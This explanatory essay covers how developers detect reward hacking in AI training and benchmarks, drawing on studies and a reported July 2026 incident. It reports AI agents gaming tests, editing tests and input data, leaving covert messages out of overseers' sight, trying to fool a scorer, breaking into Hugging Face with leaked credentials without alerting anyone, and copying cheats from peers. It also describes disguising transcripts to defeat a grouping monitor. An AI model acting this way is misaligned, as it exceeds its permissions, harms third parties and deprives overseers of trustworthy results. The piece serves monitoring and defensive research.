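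Most of the cheating that Meerkat found on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, came from a developer. Each entry on the test's public leaderboard combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. The top entry in March 2026 used a scaffold called ForgeCode, which added a file of guidance to the model's prompt. Stein and colleagues found that this file supplied the answer for two tasks, and they confirmed nine successful runs that used it. For one task, the file named the expected answer and described an earlier run that had failed by giving a different one.

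Of ForgeCode's 364 successful runs, 110 referred to the guidance, though much of it looked like ordinary advice on installing software. Removing only the confirmed cases lowers the entry's score slightly. Replacing all runs that mentioned the guidance with the same model's results in another scaffold lowers the score from 81.8% to 71.7%, which would move the entry from first place to fourteenth.

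In these runs the model was following guidance that somebody had given it, so they are not evidence of a reward exploit in the policy, and repairing the training rewards would not prevent them. Among about 900 successful runs from six other scaffolds, Meerkat found only one attempt by a model to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 had to rewrite an old COBOL program in Python but instead altered the original program and its input data. The attempt failed because the grading software restored the data and checked for the Python program, which was missing.

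The reviewing model mattered here too. With Claude Opus 4.6, Meerkat found both tasks with leaked answers and raised one false alarm. With GPT-5.4 it found one and raised three false alarms, and with GPT-5.4-mini it found neither and raised four.

Grouping works best when related transcripts resemble each other, so an attacker can weaken it by disguising them. Stein and colleagues added chosen text to the transcripts of a simulated misuse campaign to scatter them across unrelated groups. Meerkat's average precision fell from 0.10 to 0.01, close to random ranking. The attack required access to the model that Meerkat used for grouping. A policy that repeats an exploit without disguising it is much easier to detect.

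### Looking for the unusual

Meerkat needs a description of what to look for, even if it is as broad as "shortcuts". Its agent also has to recognise a shortcut when it sees one. AI reviewers can be too trusting, and often accept a cheating agent's explanation if it is sophisticated enough. Hall and Thompson quote a similar warning from METR, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

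Hodoscope, an open-source tool from 2026, uses AI to direct people's attention but leaves the judgement to them. It summarises each action an agent takes, leaving out details such as file names so that the same kind of action looks alike in different projects. It then places similar summaries close together on a two-dimensional map, compares models, and highlights the parts of the map where one model's actions appear much more often than the others'. A person can click on any point there to read the action and the steps around it.

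This uncovered an unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which a model must rewrite code that the designers removed from a real software project. The map showed a cluster of commands that MiniMax M2.5 used to read the project's version history. The designers had left the original code in that history, and the model was copying it back. Claude Opus had found the same trick. After the designers closed the loophole, MiniMax's score dropped significantly.

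Hodoscope depends on a policy repeating its exploits. One exploit used in 1% of 10,000 episodes puts a cluster of at least 100 similar points on the map, while 100 unrelated exploits used once each leave scattered points that look like noise. The method also depends on differences between models, because an exploit that every model uses equally often would not stand out. During training, a developer could compare the current policy with an early checkpoint to highlight habits that have become more common, whether or not they are exploits.

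### Correct flags that people dismissed

People also make mistakes when they check flags. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. An automated system reviewed the environments before and during training, and a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged.

In April, two months after the Mythos Preview rollback, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and environment owners tested and repaired their environments. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix during the freeze and put them back only after repairs.

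The 10% figure also includes environments with broken tasks and faulty configurations, so models did not necessarily cheat in 10% of environments, let alone in 10% of episodes. But a task that is impossible to solve honestly can encourage cheating too.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. It doesn't report how often this happened or why. Such mistakes may be more likely when exploits are rare, because a reviewer who has just checked five false alarms has some reason to expect a sixth. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its automated flags more precise.

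A wrong dismissal does more harm when one decision covers a whole group. Suppose people wrongly dismiss 20% of real exploits, and an AI reviewer has grouped 98 transcripts flagged for the same exploit. If one person checks one transcript and decides for the group, there is a 20% chance that all 98 go back into training. If three people each check a different transcript and any one of them can keep the case open, the chance falls to 0.8%, provided their mistakes are independent. But if all three mistakenly believe that the task allows the behaviour, all 98 will go back into training.

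### One policy with many exploits

In a large training run with many flawed environments, the assumption that a policy has only one exploit may also be wrong. Each flaw may reward a different trick, as in Yudelson and Ivanov's varied coding environments.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model for office-style work, traces most of the reward hacking its developers saw to defects in task data and evaluation software. It finds little sign of strategic deception by the model. If exploits come mainly from such defects, a policy may learn one exploit for each distinct flaw in its environments.

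Suppose 100 of 1,000 equally common environments are flawed, and the policy cheats in every episode of those 100, using a different exploit in each environment. As with the taxpayers who used 100 equally common methods, the first exploit is easy to find but accounts for only 1% of the cheating. Reading one episode from each environment would find all 100 exploits in 1,000 checks, while random sampling would take about 7,600 checks to have a 95% chance of finding them all.

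The chance that a flag is right does not depend on how many exploits there are, as long as the reviewer recognises them all equally well. With the reviewer from the table and a prevalence of 10%, it is 69% whether the policy has one exploit or 100. The number of exploits does determine how much cheating each confirmed flag helps to remove.

In practice, the 100 flaws may have fewer causes. If they come from five faulty pieces of grading software, each used in 20 environments, finding one flaw can lead the developer to the cause of 20% of the cheating. The developer has to trace the exploit back to the faulty software, because repairing only the environment where it appeared would remove just 1%.

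A developer can estimate how varied the cheating is from the exploits already found. Suppose people confirm 40 exploits in a random sample. Of these, 36 edit the tests, two read a hidden answer file, and the other two each use a method that appears only once. Two exploits picked at random from the 40 have an 81% chance of using the same method. This probability estimates the sum of squares from the discussion of tax evasion, so a random find would on average expose about 81% of the cheating.

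Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rule for estimating how much cheating uses undiscovered methods. The share is roughly the number of methods seen only once divided by the number of exploits found, which here is 2/40, or 5%. If 30 of the 40 exploits had each used a unique method, the estimate would be 75%, and the developer would know that most of the variety was still undiscovered. Both estimates cover only exploits that the reviewers can recognise, and they depend on how narrowly the developer defines a method.

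Even a complete list of exploits may not be enough if the policy has learned to look for new ones, as the model Anthropic trained in 80 hackable environments did. Fixing all 80 environments would stop further training from rewarding those exploits, but would not by itself remove the model's motivation to get high scores.

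## Cheating passed between agents running at the same time

In the training runs described earlier, cheating spread because updates changed the model's parameters. Agents that run at the same time can also pass a cheat to each other through messages or shared code, without any change to the parameters, and the cheating can spread within hours. This happened on a large scale at OpenAI in July 2026.

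### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from each other. But they all used the same internal service to install software, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

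The timeline below combines METR's account with OpenAI's own report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Agents in an earlier ExploitGym run take control of the shared service. An alert leads staff to a message board, but they let the run continue. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents brings the service down. OpenAI replaces it, which wipes the messages. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents set up new message boards. |
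| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shares them. |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds more join the attack. |
| 12–13 July | Many agents stop running at the same moment, for unknown reasons. Hugging Face locks out the rest. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack. |

Impossible tasks played a large part. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents were more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

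Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They did not submit these answers because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, and they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers.

METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. It had AI reviewers label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The reviewers labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. METR did not check these labels in detail, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

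More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

These were test runs, so the attack spread through messages containing the plan and the credentials, not through training updates. But training had already made the agents inclined to cooperate. OpenAI found that the research model had occasionally used improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced this.

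### One accepted shortcut

We can't tell from the incident how much difference the messages made, because there was no comparison group without a board. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) includes one. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. All the agents ran released models whose parameters did not change.

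The agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test that an honest solution can't pass. Their instructions were not to tailor the code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In one experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents worked for three rounds and could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% broke the rule against tailoring code to the tests, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

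Part of that gap could come from the problems themselves, since teammates worked on the same problem and some may be easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted accepted cheats in the record and compared agents on the same set of problems:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
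| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. In another experiment, Luna agents with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from copying them. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

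Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no label, and 82% cheated when the record labeled the cheat as accepted.

Unlike the effect of a training update, the effect also faded when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. After the handover, the rates were 39% and 32%.

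Most of the experiments used one model, Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

### When a cheat spreads and when it dies out

Copying doesn't always lead to an outbreak. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce agents that cheated, then gave those agents' programs to other models as examples. After seeing five examples from one such agent, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 73.6% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 15.7% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. This is nearly the reverse of Vaid's ranking, in which OpenAI's models copied and Claude did not. The model versions and the cheats differed between the two studies, so a developer can't assume a model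 that resists one cheat will resist another.

Hu and colleagues also passed programs along chains of agents, each of which saw only passing programs from the one before. Suppose that each agent sees k programs, copies a cheat with probability c if one of them contains it, and otherwise solves the task honestly with probability u. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing programs changes at each step by a factor of roughly

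k × c / u

With five programs, a 10% chance of copying and an 80% chance of honest success, the factor is 0.6 and the cheat dies out. If honest success falls to 20%, the factor is 2.5 and the cheat spreads. The experiments fit this pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks some chains kept cheating long after the original cheater had left. An impossible task has no honest solutions to dilute them, which may be one reason the ExploitGym agents shared so many cheats.

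In Vaid's largest experiment, each of 12 networks had 256 agents, including one planted cheater, and each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for agents without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

### How many transcripts would have been enough?

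METR says "tens of thousands" of agents were launched, which means between 10,000 and 100,000. If 10,000 were launched, the 1,200 participants are 12% of them, and a reviewer who reads 24 random transcripts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one from a participant. If 100,000 were launched, participants are only 1.2%, and the reviewer needs to read 249 transcripts for the same chance.

These figures assume that the reviewer draws the sample after the board has spread. Earlier samples have to be larger:

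| When the reviewer draws the sample | Agents on the board | Transcripts needed if 10,000 launched | If 100,000 launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours after the first message | 53 | 564 | 5,651 |
| Four hours before the attack | 533 | 55 | 561 |
| After the spread | 1,200 | 24 | 249 |

(The first two rows assume that all the agents were already running, although OpenAI launched some of them later.)

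A reviewer who read 24 of 10,000 transcripts after three hours would have had a 12% chance of finding the board. Reading a few hundred at the right time would probably have revealed it before the attack. Sampling only from the 198 unsolved tasks would have made this easier. If participants were as concentrated in those tasks as the discussion was, the reviewer would have needed to read 58 transcripts instead of the 249 in the last row.

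Finding the first transcript would also have exposed the rest, because a simple search for the board's location turned up 1,196 transcripts. Similarly, the IRS found many users of the same tax shelter through one promoter's customer list.

### Why the episodes are no longer independent

When agents can communicate, a random sample from a finished set of transcripts still supports conclusions about that set, but those conclusions are less reliable for any other set, including transcripts from the same agents a few hours later.

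Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a certain cheat. Among 10,000 isolated agents, we would expect one case, and more than five would be very unlikely. If the agents can talk, there is still a 37% chance that nobody discovers the cheat, but a single discovery may now lead to hundreds of cases. Reading 300 transcripts from isolated agents and finding no cheating therefore puts an upper limit of 1% on the cheating rate for isolated agents, but not for agents that can read each other's work.

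Reading more transcripts from the same launch doesn't solve this problem. The whole launch is like a single herd in the earlier cow example, so it gives a reviewer only one observation for estimating how often such launches end in an attack, whether they read 24 transcripts or 24,000.

If agents work in separate teams, the reviewer can stratify the sample by team. Suppose there are ten teams of 100 agents, and a cheat has spread to 90 agents in one team and none elsewhere. A random sample needs 32 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding the cheat. Reading two transcripts from each team, 20 in total, gives a 99% chance. But the groups have to reflect which agents could communicate, and OpenAI believed that its agents couldn't communicate at all.

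### Recognising what the sample contains

Timing and recognition mattered more in this incident than sample size. OpenAI reports that an internal team saw agents using a message board around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board, and the on-call staff decided that they didn't need to stop it. The incident responders did not realize how significant the messages were. More samples would have shown them more examples of behavior they had already seen and judged acceptable.

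The transcripts were also hard to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the messages made little sense without their context. METR used about $400,000 in AI credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. That paid for repeated and detailed analysis, so a first check would cost less. METR's AI reviewers still made mistakes, which its staff overlooked for some time. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained some false records, so a sampled record may not be reliable.

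OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, although it built that system knowing what had gone wrong. Staff are also now expected to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.
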